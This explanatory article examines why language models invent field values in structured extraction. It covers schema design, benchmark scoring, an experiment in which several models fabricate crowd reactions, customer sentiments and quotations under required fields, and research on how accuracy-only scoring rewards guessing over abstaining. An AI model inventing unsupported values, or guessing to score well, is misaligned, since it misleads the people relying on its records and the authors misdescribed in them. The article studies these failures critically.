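# Invented values in language-model information extraction, and why their cost depends on the task

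## What extraction is and how a field can be wrong

Information extraction is the task of turning a document into a structured record by copying or normalising what the document states. A clerk does it by hand when typing the supplier, date and total from an invoice into an accounting system. Companies now give much of this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) lists invoices, medical records and the conversion of PDF files into database entries as typical uses. Older extraction software needed a fixed template for each kind of document, whereas a language model accepts a new list of fields with every request. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of ScrapeGraphAI, an open-source tool for web pages, generated about nine million logged extractions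 in two quarters of 2025.

Models sometimes return a value for a field even when the document has no information about it. Such an invented value is one kind of hallucination, and the harm it does depends heavily on how people use the record. The same false date can misplace an article in a reading list or put a claim outside a legal deadline.

### A page with three blanks

Suppose a program that saves articles sends a model a web page about growing tomatoes on a balcony and requests the title, text, date, author biography and picture. The page has a title and a few paragraphs of text, but none of the other three items. The model might return either of these two records.

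| Field | Faithful record | Record with invented values |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Tomatoes on a balcony | Tomatoes on a balcony |
| Text | Choose a pot of at least ten litres… | Choose a pot of at least ten litres… |
| Date | null | 2021-05-14 |
| Author biography | null | A gardener and writer who lives in Bristol |
| Picture | null | images/balcony-tomatoes.jpg |

Both records are well formed. The second looks more complete, and someone who sees only the record cannot tell which of its five values came from the page. The biography might be true if the author's name appeared in the model's training data. That would be recall, an answer from what the model learned in training, but it still counts as an invention in an extraction task because the page contains no biography. Brach and colleagues applied the same standard when they checked extractions by hand. Their annotators could not use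 outside knowledge and replaced every value that the page did not support with null.

### Schemas, required fields and null

A schema lists a record's fields and the type of value each may hold. Developers commonly write it in JSON Schema, a notation for describing records in JSON, which is a plain-text format for named values. According to JSON Schema's *object* reference, a field is optional unless the schema names it in a list called "required". The model must include every required field. An enum is a field whose value must come from a fixed list, such as an address type that can only be "residential" or "business".

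Null is the explicit value for "this field has no content". It differs from zero, false and empty text, and JSON Schema's *null* reference warns that it also differs from leaving the field out. If a schema requires a date field and allows only text in it, a record is invalid whether the date is null or the field is missing.

These rules determine whether a model can leave a field blank. Several providers enforce schemas through constrained decoding, which restricts the model at each step to tokens (the word fragments it generates) that keep the output valid. In its *Structured Outputs* guide, OpenAI promises that the model will not omit a required field or return an enum value from outside the list. That promise covers the record's form but not its truth. When OpenAI launched the feature in August 2024, the developer Simon Willison noted that every field had to be listed as required. The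 guide's sample schema for research papers requires a title, authors, an abstract and keywords, and it permits only text for the abstract. Given a paper without an abstract, a model bound by that schema can return empty text or make up an abstract. It cannot return null unless the developer adds null to the permitted types.

*SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, sets fallback rules in its prompt for required fields that the model cannot fill. The model should use the schema's default value if there is one, the first value on the list if the field is an enum, and the placeholder "#" if the field holds text. It may return null only where the schema explicitly allows it. A "#" is easy to spot, but the enum rule is more troublesome because it can hide a missing value. If "residential" came first on the list, an address of unstated type would be returned as "residential" and look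 the same in the record as one that really was residential.

### Four kinds of error

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) compares each model's output with a reference record that human annotators made from the same document. It distinguishes three states of a field: present (holds a value), null (explicitly empty) and missing (absent from the output). Comparing the two records field by field separates the possible errors.

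| Reference record | Model's output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Null | A value | Invented value |
| A value | Missing or null | Omission |
| A value | A different value | Wrong value |
| Any | Broken JSON or wrong nesting | Structural error |

Ferguson and colleagues define omission as a field in the missing state. Returning null when the source states a value loses the same information, so it belongs in the same row.

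One real page can produce all three errors of content. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, shows what several systems extracted from a payment statement from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance for people on low incomes. The statement groups claims under the headings approved, denied and suspended. The first claim is approved, and the service line beneath it shows an allowed amount of $716 but no status. Datalab, a commercial extraction service, copied "APPROVES" from the claim into the service line's blank status field, which is an invented value. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did not return the $716, which is an omission. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, gave the approved claim the heading for denied claims, which is a wrong value.

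Datalab's invented value, "APPROVES", is a word on the page, but it belongs to a different field. A check that only searched the document for the returned text would have accepted it.

Structural errors are usually easier to catch, since software rejects the record before anyone relies on it. In the tests by Ferguson and colleagues, 31 of 103 invalid outputs failed because of a stray comma before a closing brace. Some structural errors are also easy to repair. In one case from *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset of experiments on cold spray (a process that coats surfaces with metal particles), the model wrote "Laser_PWR_Value" for the field "Laser_Power_Value". A program matched the two names by their similarity and put the value in the correct field.

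A missing field is harder to interpret. *HUGO-CS* points out that the article may not have discussed the attribute, in which case the model should have returned an empty value instead of dropping the field, or the article may have reported the value and the model overlooked it. The output looks the same either way, and *HUGO-CS* initially flagged every article with such a fault for people to label again. An explicit null at least shows that the model marked the field as blank, though the null may be wrong.

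Even deliberate blanks can be recorded in different ways. Brach and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to redo extractions that other models had made from the same pages. The original outputs marked blanks with the text "NA", while the new ones used null or an empty value. This difference alone accounted for 22.5% of all changed values, which would be wrongly counted as errors if the blank markers were treated as different values. Another 15.3% of the changes filled a field that the original had left blank, and 13.8% blanked a field that the original had filled. So the models often disagreed about whether there was anything to extract, and the comparison alone cannot show which was right.

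### Valid output and correct output

The benchmark by Ferguson and colleagues has 12,867 values to extract from 35 PDF documents in five domains, including credit agreements and company filings. Six models produced valid output in 51% of 210 attempts, and only 72.9% of the fields in the valid outputs were correct.

Later work by Singh and colleagues found the same gap in 21 models that followed their schemas almost perfectly. The best of them got 83.0% of values exactly right on text. The scoring gives no credit for "United States" where the reference has "American", so some of the remaining 17% would do no harm in practice. Strict scoring explains less of the result from Brach and colleagues, who had every value in 100 schema-valid extractions by GPT-5-nano compared with the source page by hand. The annotators changed 272 of 858 values, or 31.7%. They started from the model's drafts, which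 may have anchored their judgement, so the true share could be higher. The figure combines inventions with wrong values and omissions, and GPT-5-nano is a small, cheap model, so the result does not show how often current models invent values.

### How a benchmark scores a blank

Zhang and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of returned values that are right) with recall (the share of expected values that the system found). For single fields, both measures include every field in the schema, even those the document leaves blank. A null on a blank field is correct and counts as much as a correct title. An invented value on a blank field lowers both precision and recall, exactly as a wrong value or an omission does. If the output lacks a field altogether, they treat it as null.

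The faithful record of the tomato page scores five out of five under these rules. The record with three invented values scores two out of five, or 40%. A record with only the title and the text would also score five out of five, although Ferguson and colleagues would class its other three fields as missing.

Crediting a correct null is sound, because otherwise a system could guess at every blank field without losing points. But the rules also give the same score, 80%, to a record whose only fault is an invented date and to one whose only fault is a missing title. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish these errors because an invention can put false information into whatever uses the record, while an omission loses true information.

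The best system on the newer benchmark scored 95.6% overall. It is made by LlamaIndex, the company that built the benchmark. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 93.6%. Despite these high scores, Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms. A score of 95.6% could result from many different mixtures of inventions, omissions and wrong values.

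### Errors out of how many?

The error rate for invented values can vary greatly with the choice of denominator. Suppose a model correctly returns every date that is present and invents one on 5% of the pages that have none. It processes two collections of 10,000 pages each, with 1,000 pages lacking a date in the first and 9,000 in the second. As a share of all pages, its rate of invented dates is 0.5% in the first collection and 4.5% in the second, even though it is 5% of the pages without a date in both.

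| | 1,000 pages lack a date | 9,000 pages lack a date |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dates returned | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Invented dates returned | 50 | 450 |
| All dates returned | 9,050 | 1,450 |
| Inventions per page without a date | 5% | 5% |
| Inventions per page in the collection | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Inventions per date returned | 0.6% | 31% |

The model behaves identically in both cases, but when more pages lack a date, it has more chances to invent one and fewer genuine dates to return. If *b* is the share of pages without a date and *r* is the rate at which the model invents one on those pages, the share of returned dates that are false is *rb* / (*rb* + 1 − *b*). With *r* at 5%, that share is 4.8% when half the pages lack a date and 83% when 99% of them do. The same arithmetic applies to screening for rare diseases, where even a good test can produce mostly false alarms.

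The rate that matters depends on how it will be used. A developer comparing two models needs the 5%, because it describes the model's behaviour on blanks and does not change with the mix of pages. Someone who takes a date from the finished database needs the last row. The rate per page in the collection is the closest to a benchmark score, but it can be the most misleading of the three. In the second collection, the model handles 95.5% of the pages correctly, yet almost a third of the dates it gives are false.

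Published results need the same care, because they depend on which outputs are counted. Ferguson and colleagues report 72.9% for valid outputs, but only 4.6% when they count every field in every attempt. Company filings, a document type with a 369-field schema, supplied 84% of those fields, and no model produced any valid output for them. Excluding the filings raises the 4.6% to 28.0%. The 72.9% is also biased, because the valid outputs tended to be for the easier documents.

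### Four questions about the use of a value

Even with the right denominator, a rate treats all inventions alike. Before anyone can calculate what an invented value costs, they need to know four things about its use:

- What action does the value trigger? A date may only set the order of a reading list, or it may cause a program to delete everything older than five years.
- Can anyone see the error? The invented picture on the tomato page points to a file that does not exist, so a broken image appears as soon as someone opens the record. The invented biography reads like any other biography.
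- Can someone undo it? Correcting the date restores the order of the list, but it does not bring back a deleted file that had no copy.
- Who bears it? It may be the person who chose to use the tool and can stop using it. With a false biography it may be the author, who might never learn that the record exists.

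## An experiment on required fields

Whether a model leaves a field blank depends partly on whether the answer format allows it. Usman (2026) tested this in *PhantomFill* by giving thirteen language models the same input and question while changing only the form of the answer. The effect was clearest in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The input mentioned replies to a social-media post but did not include their text. GPT-5.5 invented something in one of 40 trials when it described the replies in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill required fields.

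### One question in three formats

The main set of inputs consisted of forty posts on subjects such as health claims, city policy and parenting. Each post came with counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. The model had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

- **Prose.** The model wrote two to four sentences and could simply say that it had no replies to read.
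- **A schema with an escape value.** The model filled in a JSON record in which every field had a way to signal missing evidence. Enums included the value "insufficient_evidence", and text fields and lists could be null.
- **A schema with required fields.** The record needed a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation. No field had a value for missing evidence.

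Nine of the models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and had between 0.8 and 26 billion parameters. The other four were GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Each model had 40 trials per format, except Opus, which had 53 with each schema.

### Scoring and controls

The input contains no replies, so any concrete value in a field is invented. A short program can count the fields that hold a concrete value instead of an escape value. Nobody has to judge whether a summary is plausible, and scoring the same record twice always gives the same result.

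The sentiment "positive" is arguably not a pure invention, because 12,400 likes are some evidence of approval, though weak. But only the text of the replies could supply the themes and the quotation. GPT-5.5 also reported that opinion was "mixed", which a count of likes does not support either.

Scoring the prose required a judge, and Usman used another language model. A second judge from a different model family agreed with it in 93% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. The prose results are therefore somewhat less certain than the others.

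A model that never gave a concrete answer would score perfectly on these inputs. To detect such a model, Usman included posts with three replies that all supported the same answer, so a concrete answer was correct. A second set of inputs, described below, used customer support tickets with and without a transcript of the call. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every required field correctly in all 20 trials.

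### Results for the thirteen models

The table shows how often each model invented a reaction to a post without replies.

| Model | Prose | Schema with escape value | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
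| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |

With required fields, ten of the thirteen models invented reactions in 100% of their answers. This is weaker evidence about the format's effect than it seems, because nine of the ten were open-weight models, and eight of those already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, which left little room for an increase.

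The evidence that the format causes inventions therefore rests mainly on GPT-5.5. The 95% confidence intervals for its invention rates are 0 to 13% in prose and 91 to 100% with required fields, so chance cannot explain the difference. An inability to recognise missing evidence cannot explain it either, because GPT-5.5 used the escape value in every trial that offered one.

The three Claude models behaved differently. Sonnet invented reactions at about the same rate in every format. Opus rarely invented them in any format, and with required fields it refused to fill in the record in 39 of 53 trials. Haiku invented a reaction in more than half of its prose answers, but with required fields it refused in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill them.

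Usman concludes that resistance comes from training, not size, since the smallest and largest Claude models resisted and the middle one did not. This is plausible, but the three models also come from different releases. The experiment did not vary any model's training, so it cannot show which part of the training made the difference.

### Fields with room for a disclaimer

The second set of inputs was twenty support tickets. Each listed details such as the length of the call, the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's words it had only the note "call audio not transcribed". The required fields were the customer's sentiment (an enum), a list of main complaints and a representative quotation.

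GPT-5.5 produced no inventions in prose or with the escape value, and at least one in every record with required fields. The errors were concentrated in one field:

| Required field | Type | Records with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Enum | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the text field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quotation was available. The enum did not allow such a note, so the model gave a sentiment, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. These counts show no invented quotations on the tickets, although the abstract of *PhantomFill* says that GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard.

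Someone reading the whole record might notice that it describes a customer as frustrated even though the customer's words are unavailable. A dashboard that counts frustrated customers uses only the enum field, where the false value can't be distinguished from a correct one.

None of the Claude models invented anything about the tickets in any format, even though Sonnet had invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials with required fields. Usman suggests that models may learn in training that attributing made-up statements to one person is harmful, while summarising a crowd is ordinary inference. Another possible explanation is that the ticket schema asked for a verbatim quotation, which makes the missing evidence more obvious. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that a model's rate of invention on one kind of field can be a poor guide to its rate on another.

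### The cost of a refusal

When fields were required, Haiku and Opus mostly avoided inventing values by breaking the schema. Software usually rejects such output, as it does other structural errors, which keeps false values out of the database but leaves the document unprocessed. If the software then sends the document to a more compliant model, it may get an invented value.

On the tickets, Opus refused in a less disruptive way. It returned valid JSON in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program could read that answer and send the ticket to a person if the developer had prepared for it. On the posts, GPT-5.5 with an escape value was the only combination of model and format that produced neither invented values nor broken records.

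### Telling the model not to guess

Usman told the models not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when they had no data on reactions. This instruction cut the rate of inventions from 39% to 4% when the models answered in prose on an earlier version of the task.

When fields were required, GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models invented values as often with the instruction as without it. Opus avoided inventing values in both cases. Phi-4's invention rate fell from 100% to 0% with the instruction because it returned null in every field, although the schema did not allow null. Each model had only ten trials, and ten inventions out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, so the instruction may have had a modest effect that the test missed.

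Phi-4 could return those nulls because the schema was only an instruction in the prompt, which a model can disregard. Constrained decoding forces the output to follow the schema.

### How constrained decoding removes the blank

A language model generates text one token at a time. With constrained decoding, each step works as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
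2. A program compares the text so far with the schema and finds the tokens that could continue a valid record.
3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
4. The system picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

If *A* is the set of permitted tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for token *t*, the new probability of a permitted token *t* is *p*(*t*) divided by the sum of *p* over all tokens in *A*.

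Suppose a model reaches the sentiment field for a ticket that has no transcript. The numbers below are made up, and for simplicity each value counts as one token.

| Value | Model's own probability | If the schema forbids null | If the schema permits null |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| frustrated | 6% | 60% | 6% |
| neutral | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| satisfied | 1% | 10% | 1% |

The model gives null by far the highest probability, but when null isn't allowed, the most likely result is "frustrated". The record would look the same if the model had given "frustrated" a probability of 96% from the start.

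The rescaling keeps the permitted values in the same proportion to one another, so permitting null restores only the probability the model originally gave it. If a model gives null 1% and the three sentiments the other 99%, it will still name a sentiment 99 times out of 100.

What a model can do without null depends on the type of field:

| Required field without null | Ways left to signal a blank |
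|---|---|
| Free text | Empty text, or words such as "not stated" |
| Text restricted to a date format | None, except a date that readers have agreed to treat as blank |
| Enum | None, unless the list includes a value such as "unknown" |
| Number | None, except an agreed number such as −1 |
| List | An empty list, unless the schema sets a minimum length |

OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature supports date formats, numerical limits and minimum list lengths. Developers use such restrictions to keep data tidy, but they can also remove the last place to record that a value is missing. For the tomato page, a date field could hold "no date given" if it accepted plain text, but would have to hold a date if it were restricted to the date format.

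Usman tested enforced schemas on five open-weight models. Without an escape value, the models invented reactions in 98 to 100% of trials; with one, they did so in 100%. Across 203 trials by the paper's count (its table lists 40 per model, or 200), the models never used the escape value for the sentiment, themes or quotation, but used it twelve times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical case of this kind, the model labelled the reaction positive, listed three themes, quoted a reply that nobody had written, and marked the evidence as insufficient to judge the controversy.

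Usman interprets this as the models refusing to use the escape value wherever using it would mean giving no answer. A simpler reading is that they gave it very little probability in the three decisive fields. This is consistent with their prose answers, where the same five models invented reactions 82 to 100% of the time. All twelve uses of the escape value came from two models, which is weak evidence for any strategy.

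The enforced test did not include GPT-5.5 or the Claude models. Haiku could not have refused in prose under enforcement, so its 0% does not show what it would do under constrained decoding.

### The nullable field as a remedy

OpenAI does not allow optional fields, but a developer can get the same effect by giving a field a union type (a list of permitted types) that includes null. A date field, for example, would have the type `["string", "null"]` instead of `"string"`.

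If an enum field can be null, the developer should include null in its list of allowed values. One example in OpenAI's guide permits text or null for a temperature unit but lists only "F" and "C" as values. Under JSON Schema's ordinary rules, a value must satisfy both conditions, so null would be invalid.

The guide also warns that the model "will always try to adhere to the provided schema", which can lead to hallucinations when the input is completely unrelated to the schema. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. The warning would apply to a restaurant menu processed with a schema for research papers, but it doesn't cover the more common case of a suitable page that lacks one or two items. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field outside the schema, but the guide describes these as safety refusals. A developer who wants the model to report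 missing evidence has to include a way to do so in the schema.

In Usman's main experiment, the escape values served the same purpose as nullable fields, and their effect depended on the model. With them, GPT-5.5's rate of invented values fell from 100% to 0%, while Sonnet's stayed at 90%. Among the open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B improved from 100% to 60%, Gemma 4 e4B and Phi-4 changed slightly, and the rest did not improve. Haiku did worse with the escape values. It had refused the stricter schema outright, but it filled in the more permissive one and invented a reaction in 58% of trials.

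A nullable field also makes it easier for a model to leave out a value that the source states. Usman gives no rate of unnecessary escapes on the posts that had replies, so the experiment does not show how many true values the remedy might lose. A developer who adds null would need to test it on pages with the value as well as pages without it.

### Why models guess

A model may fill a field that it is free to leave blank, and constrained decoding does not explain why. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this tendency to two stages of training.

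In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It easily picks up regular patterns such as spelling, and it learns what a birthday looks like. But a particular person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model cannot work out a date it has not seen often enough.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by linking generation to classification. Take a set of statements in which half are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can sort them if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

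error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and *δ* measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. The fraction is also small for birthdays, because each correct date has 364 incorrect ones. So if a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it must often generate false ones, even when its training data contain no errors. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

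Later training is supposed to correct such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing. Like many school exams, these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

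Figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, show the effect. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

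Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects whether a method for reducing errors looks worthwhile. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When each question stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, the method raised every model's score. The result shows that a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a useful safeguard. It does not show how much of the guessing in existing models came from such choices.

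Benchmarks can also affect training directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that developers sometimes train models by rewarding correct answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A response without the expected number gets no reward, so this training never rewards abstaining.

This account fits extraction only in part. When a page has no date, null is the correct answer rather than an abstention, and a guess would lose points under the scoring used by Zhang and colleagues. The theory better explains the tendencies a model acquires in general training, and why its invented dates and biographies look so much like real ones.

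### The main objection

Kalai and colleagues' account implies that better scoring would lead models to abstain when they should. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this. It argues that a model has no mechanism for detecting that an answer lacks support, so rewarding abstention would only teach it to reproduce another pattern of words, with no way to tell when that pattern is appropriate. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, likewise trace hallucination to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They argue that a transformer cannot abstain because it must always generate another token.

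But "I don't know" and null are also made of tokens, and a model can generate them unless constrained decoding rules them out. GPT-5.5's results also count against the strong form of the objection because, whatever the mechanism, its abstentions depended on the evidence it had. It abstained in 39 of 40 prose answers about posts without replies, and it filled in the tickets correctly when it had the transcripts.

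Other results fit the objection better. The open-weight models had an escape value and mostly did not use it. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, some questions offered 75% or 90% of the credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as giving zero for abstaining and deducting three or nine points for a wrong answer. With those deductions, all four models scored below zero when they answered without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Telling the models the scoring rule was clearly not enough to make them abstain when they should have, although the researchers had not trained them to follow it. The more recent *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) does train models to answer or abstain according to a confidence level stated in the prompt.

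These results may differ because they involve different kinds of gaps. The model can read a note saying that a call was not transcribed, but nothing in its input shows that its memory of a birthday is unreliable. Extraction is usually closer to the first case, so abstention is a more realistic goal there than in general question answering.

A model can answer wrongly even when it has the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists from a description that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight configurations. Many errors remained even when the model answered the decisive factual questions correctly when asked them separately. Hu and colleagues attribute this to familiar associations that outweigh the details of the prompt. The "frustrated" customer could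 be a similar case, since high priority and repeated calls often go with frustration, but Usman did not test that explanation.

Wei Xing, an assistant professor, argues in ScienceAlert that companies have little commercial reason to change, because users want confident answers and checking for uncertainty takes extra computation. That argument is strongest for consumer chatbots, since a business that pays for accurate records may well prefer a blank to a false entry.

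### Other fields and newer models

Usman tested sentiment, themes, quotations and controversy, but not dates, author biographies or pictures. Dates may give different results because sentiment is open to interpretation, while a page either states its publication date or does not. A model might detect a missing date more easily, or it might supply one from memory. Usman expects medical records, code reviews and incident reports to show the same pattern as the posts and tickets, but Sonnet's results of 90% on one and 0% on the other are a good reason to doubt this.

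All the inputs were artificial and in English. The commercial models ran inside their makers' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that such instructions could only have weakened the measured effect, but an instruction to follow output formats closely would have strengthened it.

The models tested are also no longer the newest. OpenAI's guide now recommends GPT-5.6 for new projects, and companies have released other models since the experiment. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so GPT-5.5's 100% rate may not apply to current systems. Repeating the test would be easy, because Usman released the programs that generate the inputs and score the answers, and a run takes minutes.

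## Publication dates and other bibliographic details

Usman's experiment did not include publication dates, but other researchers have tested them in two ways. In a recall test, the model gets only a title or a short description and must supply the date from memory. In an extraction test, it gets the page itself. Recall tests are useful here because they show what a model produces from memory when a page gives no date. They don't measure how often it will do this when given a page, so their error rates are not extraction error rates.

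### The first of January

In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) gave the small OpenAI model gpt-4.1-mini the authors, title and year of each of 50 publications about COVID-19. The model had to return each publication's full date, its DOI (a permanent identifier registered for a published work) and several other details. Boudourides compared the answers with the records in Dimensions, a bibliographic database.

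The model returned a date for all 50 publications, usually 1 January of the right year. Its score depends on what counts as a match:

| Rule for a match | Score |
|---|---|
| The year agrees | 0.96 |
| At least 60% of the date's parts agree | 0.300 |
| The whole date agrees | 0.10 |

The main result of 0.300 overstates accuracy. The 60% rule ignores the order of a date's parts, so 1 January 2021 matches 1 March 2021 because both contain "2021" and "01". Only five of the 50 dates were exactly right. The 0.96 is not evidence of memory, because the prompt had already given the year.

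The prompt also required a date in the form YYYY-MM-DD, with no option to leave it blank or give only the year. The model had only a year, but it could complete the format by adding 1 January. The result, such as 2021-01-01, looks more precise than "2021" but contains no more information. A format check accepts it because it is a valid date in a plausible year, and comparing it with the year on the page would not reveal that the month and day were invented.

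Nobody can tell from a single record whether an article dated 1 January really came out that day, but invented dates are easier to spot in a large collection. If 10,000 articles were spread evenly over the year, about 27 would fall on each day, so a thousand dated 1 January would be suspicious. A developer can avoid the problem by letting the field hold only a year, or by adding a second field that records whether the date is exact to the day, month or year.

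The lack of a blank option may not be the whole explanation. The same prompt had no blank option for the DOI either, yet the model left the DOI empty for 38 of the 50 publications. The 12 DOIs it supplied were all wrong; eight led nowhere and four led to other works. Having the year may have made the model more likely to fill in the rest of the date.

In another part of the study, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to leave unknown dates blank. The model still gave birth dates for 1,085 of 1,527 philosophers, and 73% of those dates matched neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, two public databases. Wikidata lists Kuno Fischer's birth date as 23 July 1824, but the model gave 22 April 1824, a date that would not stand out even in a large collection.

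### What models remember about articles

Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?* describes a much larger recall test, covering 64,055 articles published in 2021. ChatGPT 4o-mini received each article's title and abstract and had to name the journal, the year and the first author's institution without web search. Thelwall also tested six other models, including the larger ChatGPT 4.1, on the most cited and the uncited articles.

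| Articles | Model | Journal correct | Year correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited | ChatGPT 4o-mini | 32.6% | 48.4% |
| Highly cited | ChatGPT 4.1 | 56.8% | 57.0% |
| Uncited | ChatGPT 4o-mini | 2.7% | 29.8% |
| Uncited | ChatGPT 4.1 | 6.4% | 21.5% |

Every article was from 2021, so a program that always answered "2021" would have got every year right. The models did better on highly cited articles, which had probably appeared more often in their training data. Still, ChatGPT 4o-mini gave the wrong journal for a corrosion article with 448 citations and dated it 2023.

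These rates come from models that had been told to guess. In a pilot with 25 other articles, Thelwall first asked ChatGPT to "report" the details, and it often left fields blank, sometimes with an explanation that the title and abstract did not contain the information. He changed "report" to "guess" because he wanted to measure the model's knowledge. This removed the behaviour that a developer wants for extraction. Thelwall does not say how often ChatGPT left fields blank, so the pilot shows that the wording matters but not how much.

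Invented values can become harder to spot as models improve, as the answers for institutions show. ChatGPT 4o-mini's most common answer for several groups of articles was "University of XYZ", an obvious placeholder, which it gave 2,727 times for the 11,593 articles from the journal *IEEE Access*. ChatGPT 4.1 never used this placeholder for the uncited articles. Its most common answer for them was the National University of Pharmacy in Kharkiv, which is a real institution and the most common one among those articles. That is a better guess, but when it is wrong, nothing in the record shows the error.

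### When the model can search

Thelwall tried one article on ChatGPT 5 with web search, and every detail it gave was correct, including the exact publication date. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested search on 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were each given a paper's title and first author and asked to write its BibTeX entry, a structured reference for scientific manuscripts. The test lies between recall and extraction, because a model starts with a description of the paper but may find the paper's page.

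The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. The table gives the share of fields that were wrong or missing. The popular papers appeared between 2010 and 2022 and were among the most cited in their disciplines. The recent ones appeared in 2025 or 2026, mostly after the models' training data ended.

| Field | All papers | Popular papers | Recent papers |
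|---|---|---|---|
| Issue number | 28.0% | 25.9% | 40.7% |
| DOI | 24.5% | 10.0% | 47.8% |
| Pages | 22.5% | 6.8% | 58.6% |
| Title | 19.4% | 9.4% | 28.4% |
| Volume | 16.7% | 10.2% | 42.8% |
| Journal or conference | 12.4% | 2.6% | 33.0% |
| Year | 11.7% | 1.3% | 33.0% |
| Author | 8.9% | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| Type of publication | 8.9% | 0.6% | 27.6% |

Most of these errors were not inventions. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.0% came from another work or the wrong version, and 1.8% had no source the researchers could identify. Many title errors were differences in formatting. The accuracy figures for authors, however, are inflated because the test checked only the first author's surname. When all the surnames had to match, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points.

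Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models relied heavily on memory even though they could search. The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so failure to search was not the main problem. But the companies that provide the models do not disclose whether a model copied a value from a page it found or wrote it from memory after searching. Search engines may also have covered the newest papers poorly. GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for artificial intelligence papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training data ended before either year. Rao and Callison-Burch themselves attribute that drop to search coverage.

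Some fields tended to be wrong together. When the year was wrong or missing, so was the venue (journal or conference) in 87% of cases and the DOI in 91%. When the venue was wrong, the DOI was too in 98% of cases. Title errors came with an author error only 33% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch interpret the first pattern as a sign that the model had described a different paper, and they recommend checking author, year and venue to catch such swaps.

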